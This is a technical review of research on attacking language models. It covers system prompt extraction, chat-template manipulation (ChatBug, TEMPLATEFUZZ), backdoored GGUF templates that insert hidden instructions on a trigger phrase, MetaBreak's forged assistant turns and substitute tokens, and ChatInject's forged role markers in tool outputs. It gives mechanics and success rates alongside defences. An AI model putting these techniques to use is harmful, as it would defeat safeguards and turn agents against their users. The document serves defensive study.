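| Mistral Small | 65.5% | 24.1% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
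| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50.0% | 29.4% | 26.5% | 0% |

Sahu and colleagues think the models treat the YAML request as routine formatting. This is plausible and fits the success of translation in the capture-the-flag contest. In both cases, the attacker asks the model to transform the text without challenging the rule that protects it.

The judge gave one yes-or-no verdict and counted a paraphrased rule as a leak, the same as a complete API key, so the 95.7% for GPT-4.1-mini isn't the share of keys stolen. The percentages for the last three models can't be fractions of 46 but fit totals of 29, 30 and 34, so the researchers apparently used fewer prompts for those models.

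A third kind of study counts applications. According to Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs in 2025 and found 92.2% vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. Thousands of them can share one underlying model, so this share of exposed products can't be compared directly with the 82% of models in the contest.

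### From a leaked prompt to a jailbreak

A leaked prompt shows an attacker the exact wording of the rules, the expected reply format and the tools the model can call. If the prompt contains a secret token for detecting injections, the attacker can imitate it. If a restriction exists only in the prompt, such as an instruction that a shop's chatbot discuss only the shop, the attacker knows what to override.

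Developers train a model's refusal to help with weapons into its weights, which don't change when someone reads the system prompt. An extraction request also asks for text that is usually harmless, so a model can reveal its prompt and still refuse a dangerous request in the next message. Nayan and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions, where successful extraction doesn't establish successful jailbreaking.

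IH-Benchmark offers some indirect evidence that whether a model leaks information is a poor guide to which other rules it will break. With reasoning enabled, Grok 4.20 kept to its system prompt's limits on topic and stance 98.9% of the time, but followed its disclosure rules only 68.5% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite protected information better, at 81.5%, but obeyed rules about which tools it could use only 35.8% of the time. However, none of these categories measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

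A leaked system prompt plausibly helps with some jailbreaks, particularly where the prompt contains most of the safety rules, but none of the three extraction studies from 2026 tested how much. Serpa and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful content from their claims. A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same model and the same harmful requests, show only one group the system prompt, and compare their success rates.

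### Secrecy as a boundary or as a layer

OWASP's guidance, which Serpa and colleagues quote, warns developers against treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. The reasoning is straightforward. The model has to read the prompt in order to follow it, so the text is always available for it to repeat, translate or reformat. The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

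1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to extract a hidden system prompt had a 2% chance of success, a made-up figure, and the attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may block the same request every time, but an attacker can vary the request and needs only one complete leak.

Serpa and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep anything that would hurt them if exposed out of the prompt, and to enforce important rules outside the model. An application can store an API key itself and use it when the model requests a tool, so the key never enters the model's context. Ordinary code can check a price before the sales bot's offer becomes binding. Both measures still work if the entire prompt leaks.

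Developers still have reason to make extraction difficult. In the encoding study, rewriting the system prompt cut Gemini-2.5-flash's YAML leak rate from 60.9% to 4.3% without retraining. The same kind of rewrite left GPT-4.1-mini leaking most of its prompts, so developers would need to test it on the model they use.

Nayan and colleagues propose a separate detector, AdvGuard, which examines each query before the model receives it. A small classifier first looks for obvious extraction attempts. AdvGuard then represents each query as a vector e and compares it with earlier queries from the same session:

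similarity(i, j) = (e_i · e_j) ÷ (‖e_i‖ × ‖e_j‖)

AdvGuard links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity score passes a threshold. A classifier then examines the resulting network for signs that someone is asking for the same thing in many ways. Against two attack programs that adapt to the model's replies, it kept the rate of exact leaks at or below 0.01 and partial matches at or below 0.09. In tests that mixed ordinary and hostile queries, AdvGuard wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones.

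Most of the winning conversations in the capture-the-flag contest consisted of one message, which would leave the detector no history to compare, so detection would depend entirely on the first classifier. AdvGuard also can't detect an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts, or instructions that arrive in a web page. It can slow extraction and alert the developer, which is useful if a leak would be a nuisance, but it is a weak safeguard for a password.

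Hiding the prompt offers no protection against API callers, who write the system prompt themselves. If hierarchy training has worked, their text carries more authority there than the same words would in a user message.

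## What happens to refusals when the chat template changes?

Developers train a model to refuse, and to rank its instructions, on sequences whose markers are always in the standard places. Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the person writing the input doesn't have to follow the chat template, even though the model does, and they called the resulting weakness ChatBug. If an attacker changes the markers around a harmful request, the model receives a sequence unlike the ones on which it learned to refuse.

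Jiang and colleagues describe the attacker as any malicious user who knows the template, and they consider this a mild assumption because many templates are public. But changing the template also requires local weights or an unusually permissive API. Jiang and colleagues changed the format for GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, but the APIs for Claude and Gemini didn't allow it.

### Removing or replacing the markers

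The first family of ChatBug attacks, format mismatch, leaves the message m alone and alters or deletes the markers around it, so that b + r1 + m + e + b + r2 becomes:

x′ = b′ + r1′ + m + e′ + b′ + r2′

The second family, message overflow, keeps the markers and adds a short string s after the assistant header:

x′ = b + r1 + m + e + b + r2 + s

Since s is the beginning of a compliant reply, message overflow is prefilling under another name.

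Jiang and colleagues sent the 520 AdvBench requests to eight models and scored the replies with refusal matching and Llama Guard 2. The table gives the Llama Guard 2 results for the four models that best show the pattern. Vicuna is an older chat model with a very simple format.

| What the attacker changed | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.9% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
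| Removed all markers | 55.6% | 12.7% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Used ChatML instead | 9.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Used Vicuna's format instead | 4.6% | 0% | 1.5% | 77.7% |
| Added a stock opening to the reply | 83.8% | 36.4% | 84.2% | 51.0% |
| Added an opening written for the request | 53.9% | 20.8% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| Added openings from an uncensored model | 90.4% | 31.3% | 94.1% | 66.0% |

Removing the markers raised the attack success rate on every model, but using the wrong markers often didn't. Llama-3-8B still refused almost everything in ChatML, which isn't its own format. Mistral-7B complied less often in the two foreign formats than in its own, and refusal matching shows the same drop, so it was producing more stock refusals. Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusals can transfer from one template to another. GPT-3.5 is the exception in the table, since Vicuna's format raised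 the attack success rate as much as removing the markers did.

For 50 harmful instructions, Jiang and colleagues also calculated how likely the model was to produce the first few tokens of the desired answer, with and without markers. Removing the markers made the first ten tokens about 10^10 times more likely. A tenfold increase at each token is enough to produce this ratio, which doesn't show how likely the answer became in absolute terms.

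Changing the template can also make an ordinary jailbreak prompt more effective. On Llama-2, prompts from GPTFuzzer, a program that mutates known jailbreaks, succeeded 7.3% of the time with the markers in place and 83.3% with them removed, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The success rate of ArtPrompt, which replaces suspicious words with pictures made of keyboard characters, rose from 5.8% to 94.0%. Removing the markers without a jailbreak prompt succeeded only 12.7% of the time on this model, so combining the two methods was far more effective than using either alone.

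*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) shows that even adding one space to the end of the template can bypass refusals. It also notes that developers often document their training templates poorly. Someone who sets up an open-weight model from incomplete documentation could plausibly weaken its refusals by accident.

### Training the model on broken templates

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences on Vicuna-7B. Self-Reminder adds a system prompt asking the model to behave responsibly. SafeDecoding changes how the model's tokens are picked, to make harmful replies less likely. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. The researchers also ran MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following scored out of 10, to see whether each defence made the model less useful.

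| Defence | Markers removed | ChatML used instead | Stock opening | Opening written for the request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

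Jiang and colleagues stress that adversarial training made Vicuna less helpful. By their comparison, it fell from roughly the level of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below that of the 7-billion one. This is the main evidence for their view that developers have to trade safety against helpfulness here, and it is rather thin, since it comes from one small model and a drop of 0.26 points. Self-Reminder reduced helpfulness by nearly as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

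A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the model on the same kinds of attack they had trained it on, using 60% of their augmented dataset for training and the remaining 40% for testing. The result doesn't show how the model would respond to a template that wasn't in the dataset.

### Searching for a template that works

Shen and colleagues automated the search for such templates. Their program, TEMPLATEFUZZ, borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of slightly altered inputs. It starts from the developer's own template and has one rule for altering each of the five elements:

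- It replaces the system message with one that encourages harmful answers.
- It adds made-up earlier messages.
- It swaps or deletes role markers.
- It replaces or deletes delimiters.
- It adds a compliant opening after the generation hint, or deletes the hint.

In each round, the program picks a promising template and a rule, and a language model (DeepSeek-Chat) writes the replacement text. The program then tries the new template on harmful requests and on ordinary exam questions. It scores the results with a weighted sum:

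score = 0.2 × attack success + 0.8 × accuracy

The heavy weight on accuracy is meant to keep the program from choosing templates that break the model. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy with 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Deleting Llama-3-8B's template cut its accuracy by 30.2%, and the ChatBug format changes cut accuracy by more than 9.5% on average. The templates that TEMPLATEFUZZ found cut it by 1.1%. These questions can show that a model still works under the new template, but not that its harmful answers are correct.

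Shen and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.2% across twelve open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, where a request is a success if any of the five best templates gets a harmful answer. The best template for each model succeeded 90.5% of the time on average. With the default template, eleven of the twelve models had success rates below 3%.

On Llama-2-7B, the researchers also ran the search with one rule at a time:

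| Element the program could change | Best single template | Any of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 28.8% | 51.9% |
| Earlier messages | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Role markers | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Generation hint | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| All five | 95.6% | 100% |

Only the rules for role markers and delimiters test a change of format alone. The others insert new instructions, forged turns or a prefilled opening, so the 98.2% figure combines several attacks. Llama-2-7B complied with no requests under its own template and with 3.3% in ChatBug's ChatML test, but a search over delimiters found a template that worked more than half the time. It seems that many wrong formats leave refusals intact, but that an attacker who can try a hundred of them will find some that weaken refusals.

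### How far to trust the 98.2%

Shen and colleagues needed a judge fast enough for the search. They started with a list of refusal phrases, compared its results with a language-model judge's, and read the cases where the two disagreed. They then added phrases typical of compliance, such as "sure" and "example". To check the finished judge, two of the researchers labelled 520 replies by hand. They report that it caught 92.7% of the harmful replies, wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others, and had an overall accuracy of 88.3%.

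These three numbers can't all be correct. A judge's overall accuracy has to lie between its accuracy on harmful replies (92.7%) and its accuracy on the rest (100% − 8.0%, or 92.0%), and 88.3% is below both. The figures for the language-model judge have the same problem.

The error rates don't fit the headline results either. Let h be the true share of harmful replies. A judge with the stated error rates would report, on average:

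reported rate = 0.927 × h + 0.080 × (1 − h)

Even if every reply were harmful, the reported rate would be about 92.7%, but the best single template scored 99.0% on Gemma3-4B and 98.8% on DeepSeek-7B. The judge must therefore behave differently on the winning templates than on the hand-labelled sample, in which every reply came from a different template. Perhaps the winning templates produce unusually blatant replies that are easy to catch, or perhaps the search favoured templates that produce the phrases the judge checks for, whatever comes after them. Checking replies from the winning templates by hand would distinguish these explanations.

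Counting the best of five attempts also increases false positives. If the judge had an independent 8.0% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, five refusals to the same request would produce at least one false success 34% of the time.

None of this accounts for the main finding. The same researchers recorded 0% on Llama-2-7B with its default template, so few plain refusals are being miscounted, and judging errors of the stated size couldn't raise that figure to 95.6%. The evidence supports a large rise in harmful answers on all twelve models, but not a figure as precise as 98.2% or a ranking of models that differ by a few points.

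Shen and colleagues also tested five commercial models. They couldn't edit these models' templates, so they put the altered template's text inside their message. Using 100 AdvBench requests and the best five templates, they report success rates of 80% on GPT-4, 81% on DeepSeek-Chat, 89% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 100% on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The single best template averaged 63%. They give no rate for the same requests sent without an imitation template, so the results table alone doesn't show how much the template added.

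All these commercial models are old by late-2026 standards. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open-weight models under 56 jailbreak techniques and ranks gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b as the safest. The ChatBug and TEMPLATEFUZZ experiments included none of the three.

### Why a few fixed tokens matter so much

The tokens between the user's message and the reply (e + b + r2 in the notation above) may explain this. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call these tokens the template region in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the vector at the last position in this region, so anything it has computed about the request must reach that position to affect the prediction.

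The template region is also the same in every conversation, so a model can easily learn during training to use it for judging requests. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* hypothesizes that models rely on this region too much, basing their safety decisions largely on information gathered there. If so, an attacker who disrupts these tokens could prevent a refusal even though the model still understands the request.

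This fits both the effect of removing the markers and the success of the delimiter search. Llama-3-8B's refusals in ChatML are harder to explain, because that attack also replaced the delimiters in the region. The word "assistant" stayed in the header, though, and the model may treat any recognisable assistant header as a substitute for its own. Removing the markers also makes the request look like a fragment of an ordinary document, which the model may continue as a base model would. Success rates can't show which of these effects makes the attacks work.

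Changing the model's internals is a better test than changing its input. According to Hugging Face's summary of *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, detaching the safety mechanisms from the template can reduce vulnerability to jailbreaks. If so, the model already holds information about harm that doesn't depend on the template, and the weakness is in where it uses that information. Leong and colleagues call for training methods that depend less on the template region.

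The same dependence affects developers who fine-tune a model. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that when Llama-2 was fine-tuned with one template and tested with another, its safety depended on both choices. One of the paper's strategies is to leave Meta's safety prompt out of the fine-tuning data and add it back when people use the model.

Repairs to a model's refusals can be just as tied to one format. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares several repair methods under matching and mismatched templates. On Llama-2, an existing method called SSRD left an attack success rate of 3.1% when the defender used the same template as the attacker, and 46.3% when the defender used a raw format. The paper's own method, ROPD, kept the rate between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the attacker had used, as long as the defender kept the model's "self" template.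 ROPD's rate also rose when the defender switched to the raw format.

### When somebody else wrote the template

So far, the attacker has been someone who runs the model and changes its template. Most people who run an open-weight model have never read its template, and they may have got it from someone other than the model's developer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the person running the model is the victim.

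Many people download models as GGUF files, which bundle the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template. The weights are usually compressed to run on modest hardware. Developers typically publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the GGUF files. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

Since the template is a program, it can contain conditions. Let T be the original template, c the conversation, t a trigger phrase and p a hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues replaced T with a new template T′:

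T′(c) = p + T(c) if the user's latest message contains t

T′(c) = T(c) otherwise

When the trigger is present, the template inserts the hidden instruction into the system part of the sequence, ahead of the developer's system prompt. Without the trigger, the model receives the same sequence as before, so testing it on ordinary messages can't reveal the change. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. An attacker can download a model, replace its template and upload the file again to a site where other people will find it, without changing the weights or having access to the training data or the victim's computer.

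The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. They chose triggers that people might well type unprompted, such as a polite request for a precise answer. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. They ran 500 questions under four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger. Neither the trigger nor the altered template changed it much alone, but together they reduced it to 14.8%.

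Larger models in the same family were often easier to sabotage. With the hidden instruction active, accuracy was 19.2% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.2% for the 70-billion one. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't establish cause. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, with an accuracy of 67.6%.

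In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models never produced the link unless the backdoor was active. When it was, they included a visible link about 90% of the time on average, a link concealed in an HTML comment 81% of the time, and an encoded link 67% of the time. The results barely changed across four popular programs for running models, because each executes the template before the model receives any input.

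The attack also worked on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking, email and travel, the triggered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 60.9% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 68.9%, compared with at most 0.8% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19.2%, but its reasoning rarely contained an explicit refusal. In 46% of the failed attacks, it concentrated on the user's task and passed over the hidden instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while reasoning. Fogel and colleagues therefore regard its better score as an accident of how it reasons, not a safety property.

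Defences against prompt injection mostly look for instructions in web pages, tool results and user messages, but this payload is never in any of them. On Agent Security Bench, another agent benchmark, three defences of this kind lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 78.7%, 82.0% and 36.2%. The third also stopped the agent from completing any harmless tasks.

### What would catch an altered template?

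Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The site's scanners look for malware, unsafe file formats and dangerous executable code. They raised no warnings, since an altered template contains only ordinary text and template commands. An earlier flaw in one popular library let templates run arbitrary code on the user's machine, and the library's developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That restriction doesn't prevent this attack because the hidden instruction acts on the model, not the computer.

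The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for checking what they download. Neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

A user can compare the downloaded template with the developer's original, line by line, and Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this. The comparison would expose any added condition, but it would also flag every legitimate change, and companies often customise their templates. A scanner could instead look for a condition on the user's words followed by a new system instruction, but an attacker can disguise this pattern by encoding the trigger or splitting up the logic. When a trustworthy original exists, the comparison is the stronger check, and it takes very little effort.

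In two demonstrations by Fogel and colleagues, hidden instructions made agents act against their users. A shopping agent sent the full details of a test card to the attacker's server in all four triggered trials, and a coding agent planted a credential-stealing script in a web app. The researchers didn't test whether an altered template can make a model answer harmful requests like those in AdvBench. The closest evidence comes from TEMPLATEFUZZ, where the best template that changed only the system message got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B to 28.8% of requests. A hidden instruction would be in the same position. A malicious template could also write a compliant opening after the assistant header, since it controls that part of the sequence too, but Fogel and colleagues didn't test this either.

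### Using the template to protect the model

A developer can use the same position for safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label what remains as untrusted content. They tested seven models on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless questions each. Averaged over the seven models, the refusal rates for the jailbreak prompts were:

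| Setup | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 61.1% |
| Safety system prompt | 67.1% |
| Safety template | 69.4% |
| Both | 73.4% |

The researchers argue that safety rules in a template are harder to get around than rules in a system prompt. The difference is only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts per model. Results also varied a lot between models. Adding only the template did not change Mistral-8B's refusal rate of 29%. Llama-3.1-70B refused 63% of the prompts with both protections, fewer than with the template alone (70%) or the system prompt alone (73%).

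The models almost never refused the harmless questions, but these were plain factual questions from a reading comprehension test. They are much easier to recognize as harmless than harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI's hierarchy-trained model wrongly refused. A safety template might cause unnecessary refusals of such requests.

A company that hosts a model can easily add lines to its chat template, as Fogel and colleagues did, and users who reach the model through a chat window can't remove them. But anyone who downloads the same model can delete those lines just as easily.

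## What happens when a message contains the delimiters?

Someone using an ordinary chat window can't edit the chat template, but they can type the characters that spell its markers. So can anyone who writes a web page that an agent will fetch.

### From typed characters to token IDs

Suppose a student asks Microsoft's Phi-3-mini what its assistant marker means, and types the marker itself in the question. Write U for the user marker, E for the end marker and A for the assistant marker. The server puts the question into the template and passes the result to the tokenizer. If the tokenizer looks for the spellings of special tokens, it finds one in the question and gives it the reserved ID, 32001. Leaving out line breaks, the model receives:

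U + What does + A + mean? + E + A

The user's turn breaks off after two words, and an assistant turn begins with "mean?". The model never receives a question about a marker.

If the tokenizer splits special tokens in the question, the typed marker becomes ordinary text:

U + What does + six ordinary tokens + mean? + E + A

The model can now answer the student. Willison lists the six token IDs as 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. ID 29989 appears twice because it encodes the vertical bar on each side of the word "assistant".

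A server can also reject the message, or it can delete the marker, which turns a question about the marker into "What does mean?" Both options prevent the forgery, but they interfere with honest questions about chat formats.

Cleaning the input doesn't stop the model from writing markers itself. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby endoftext*, found that GPT-4 ignored an end-of-text marker in his message, but when he had the model produce the marker in its reply, the model started a new document and wrote about obesity. He guessed that the chat software stopped at the end of a conversation but not at the older end-of-document marker. OpenAI told him it wasn't worried about anyone exploiting this.

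### Where the comparison with SQL holds

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared typed delimiters to SQL injection in the 2024 post that Willison was discussing. On a website that doesn't guard against SQL injection, a visitor can type a closing quotation mark to end the data early, and the database runs whatever follows as a command. A typed delimiter ends the user's turn in much the same way.

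Karpathy's remedy is to encode the user's text with special tokens switched off and have separate code add the real markers as IDs, an approach similar to a parameterised query. He guessed that about half of existing code had related bugs, but he hadn't counted.

The comparison with databases stops holding once the IDs reach the model. A database has a parser, a program with fixed rules about which text is a command, and a language model does not. Karpathy's remedy guarantees that typed text never gets ID 32001, but no fixed rule stops the model from treating other tokens as the start of an assistant turn.

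David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. He advises limiting the damage with ordinary code, for example by withholding privileged tools from a model while it reads emails from strangers.

### MetaBreak and the platform's own wrapper

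In MetaBreak, Zhu and colleagues studied an attacker who uses a hosted chatbot or API and can't change its template. They focused on open-weight models, whose markers are public. An attacker might still use a hosted copy because the largest of these models need expensive hardware.

Earlier attacks of this kind put a forged assistant header and a compliant opening s at the end of the user's message, in the hope that the model would continue from s. But the platform puts its own template around everything the user typed so, in the notation for a single question, the model receives:

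b + r1 + m + e + b + r2 + s + e + b + r2

The last three terms close the forged reply and start a new one, which gives the model a fresh chance to refuse. Zhu and colleagues say this is why ChatBug's typed opening failed in their tests. An attack called Virtual Context, which hides the forged turn in encoded text, had the same weakness. In a sample of replies, Llama-3.3 decoded the text correctly 88.6% of the time but never continued the forged reply.

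MetaBreak gets around the wrapper by inserting several very short assistant turns in a row. The model then has examples of one assistant turn following another, so the header the platform adds looks like the next in the series. Zhu and colleagues call this turn masking.

They tested it on four models running on their own server, using 440 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of potentially unsafe request. A language model judged whether each reply helped with the request. They also ran GPTFuzzer and PAP for comparison; PAP uses a language model to rewrite each request persuasively.

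| Attack | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemma-2-27B | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 37.7% | 28.0% |
| ChatBug, typed opening | 30.2% | 37.7% | 10.2% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Virtual Context | 29.8% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 58.6% | 34.7% |
| PAP | 60.9% | 71.1% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | 67.7% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| MetaBreak | 87.3% | 45.2% | 45.5% | 69.8% | 62.0% |

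On average, MetaBreak did about as well as GPTFuzzer, but the two succeeded on different models. Adding MetaBreak's forged turns to prompts from PAP and GPTFuzzer raised their average success rates to 81.1% and 81.8%, respectively.

The 28.0% baseline shows that SORRY-Bench includes many requests that models don't refuse. Llama-3.3 answered every request in the religion category without any attack. MetaBreak's clearest advantages were in categories such as false advertising and legal advice. One of the legal advice requests is for a lease contract for a house in New Jersey. PAP did especially well on fraud and computer intrusion. MetaBreak's 62.0% therefore doesn't measure the chance of getting help with something seriously dangerous.

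Zhu and colleagues also checked the judge by hand, reading 25 supposed successes and 25 supposed failures for each attack. For MetaBreak, 84% of the successes were real, and 20% of the failures should have counted as successes. They conclude that the judge underestimates MetaBreak. But the two error rates apply to groups of different sizes:

corrected rate = 0.84 × 62.0% + 0.20 × 38.0% = 59.7%

This is slightly below the reported rate. The same calculation gives 52.4% for GPTFuzzer and 34.1% for PAP, because 40% of PAP's reported successes weren't real. With 25 replies in each group, these corrections are rough, but they suggest that MetaBreak's lead over PAP is larger than the table shows.

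### Seven online services

Zhu and colleagues then attacked the APIs for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, as well as five chatbots on Poe and HuggingChat, sites that host models from many developers.

| Service | No attack | MetaBreak | PAP | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poe, Llama-3.1-405B | 13.6% | 94.1% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Poe, Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.4% | 50.7% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| Poe, Gemma-2-27B | 14.3% | 47.5% | 39.3% | 83.9% |
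| Poe, Phi-4 | 21.4% | 39.8% | 43.0% | 21.4% |
| HuggingChat, Llama-3.3-70B | 38.2% | 71.8% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| OpenAI API, GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 55.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Anthropic API, Claude Opus 4 | 23.6% | 59.1% | 38.4% | 22.0% |
| Average | 22.3% | 59.8% | 51.6% | 43.5% |

The two API results come from a different attack. The researchers didn't know these models' markers, so they sent lists of messages labelled as assistant turns and let each provider's template add the real markers. This tests forged turns, which encoding typed markers as ordinary text would not stop. On the five chatbots, where the researchers did type markers, MetaBreak averaged 60.8%, compared with about 51% for each of the other two attacks. All seven models are now old.

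### Why removing special tokens isn't enough

Replacing MetaBreak's markers with random ordinary tokens cut its average success rate on the local models to 28.6%, almost exactly the rate with no attack. Deleting the markers cut it to 26.4%. Sanitisation therefore works well against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

An attacker who does adapt can look for ordinary tokens that affect the model in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the ordinary tokens whose embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for their IDs) were closest to those of the markers, using the distance:

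d(v1, v2) = ‖v1 − v2‖

This accounts for both the direction and the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing words, ignores length, and in most of the models ordinary tokens have much longer vectors than special tokens. So a substitute chosen by cosine similarity can point in a similar direction to the marker and still be far from it.

MetaBreak succeeded about as often with the closest substitutes as with the real markers. A filter that deletes special tokens has no effect here because the message contains none. Splitting typed markers into ordinary characters wouldn't help either. These defences block specific token IDs, but the model has no parser that checks for those IDs and responds instead to each token's vector.

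The substitutes have to be very close to the original markers. On Phi-4, a drop in the similarity score from 83.1% to 77.1% reduced the success rate by 33.9 points. A developer might therefore get some protection by also blocking the few nearest neighbours of each marker, particularly if users seldom need those strings, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

The search also requires the model's embeddings, which companies with proprietary models keep private. The evidence for it comes only from the laboratory, because Poe and HuggingChat didn't seem to remove special tokens. The researchers tested this by asking a model on each site to repeat the word "Hello" with a marker typed in the middle. A site that deleted markers should have produced a clean "Hello" every time, and neither did. The test doesn't rule out that the sites encode markers as ordinary characters, which would also reach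 the model.

MetaBreak also includes a technique for evading external filters on incoming messages. When such filters were on, this technique kept MetaBreak's success rate well above that of most of the other attacks.

### Forged turns inside tool outputs

Unlike a chatbot user who forges a turn, someone who writes a web page isn't supposed to have any place in the conversation. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested what happens when text fetched by an agent contains role markers. The attacker in these tests controls part of one tool result and can't see the user's request or the agent's instructions.

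As a harmless example, suppose an agent looks up a hotel, and the hotel's page contains a closing marker and a forged user turn asking for the answer in French. If the forgery works, the sequence includes:

b + tool + hotel page + e + b + user + answer in French + e

A model trained on the instruction hierarchy should give a request in a tool result the lowest priority, but here the request appears to come from the user.

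Chang and colleagues forged a system turn that told the model to disregard earlier instructions, followed by a user turn that contained their own instruction. The control used the same words without markers. They also had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a made-up user and assistant persuade themselves to take the extra action. They presented each dialogue both with forged markers and with plain speaker labels.

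The table gives the share of injected tasks that six open-weight models carried out. InjecAgent is a benchmark of injections that cause direct harm or steal data. The AgentDojo tests covered banking, travel and the workplace chat program Slack.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers | AgentDojo, forged dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
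| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 39.0% |

The comparison between plain text and forged markers is convincing because both versions of the injection use the same words. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed none of the plain injections but more than half of them once markers were added. Grok-2's results changed little on that benchmark. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which separates speakers only lightly and so gives an attacker less to forge.

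The results for dialogues are harder to interpret, because the dialogue's persuasion has an effect even without forged markers. On AgentDojo, a dialogue with plain labels got Qwen3 to carry out 60.9% of the injected tasks, more than forged markers did without a dialogue. For Llama 4 and Kimi K2, the forged dialogue was less effective than the short forged instruction.

The attacks also disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks without an injection, 50.9% with a plain injection and 28.3% with forged markers. Adding a forged reasoning block or the start of a tool call usually made the attack stronger. On InjecAgent, these additions raised the attack's success rate against GLM-4.5 from 57.3% to 69.3% and 72.2%.

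### Markers from another model's template

Chang and colleagues tried the markers from seven open templates on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that another model's markers sometimes work on a proprietary model. Attackers can therefore try this even if, as Zhu and colleagues assumed, they can't type the proprietary model's own markers because they don't know them. On the AgentDojo benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 6.4% of plain injections and 40.1% of those with gpt-oss markers. On InjecAgent, the share that Grok-3 carried out rose from 2.3% to 50.9% with the markers of Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

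Among the open-weight models, one model's markers worked better on another when the two templates had more similar embeddings. Kimi K2 carried out 53.7% of InjecAgent tasks written in Qwen3's format and 67.3% of those in its own. GLM-4.5 carried out at most 0.3% of them in any other model's format.

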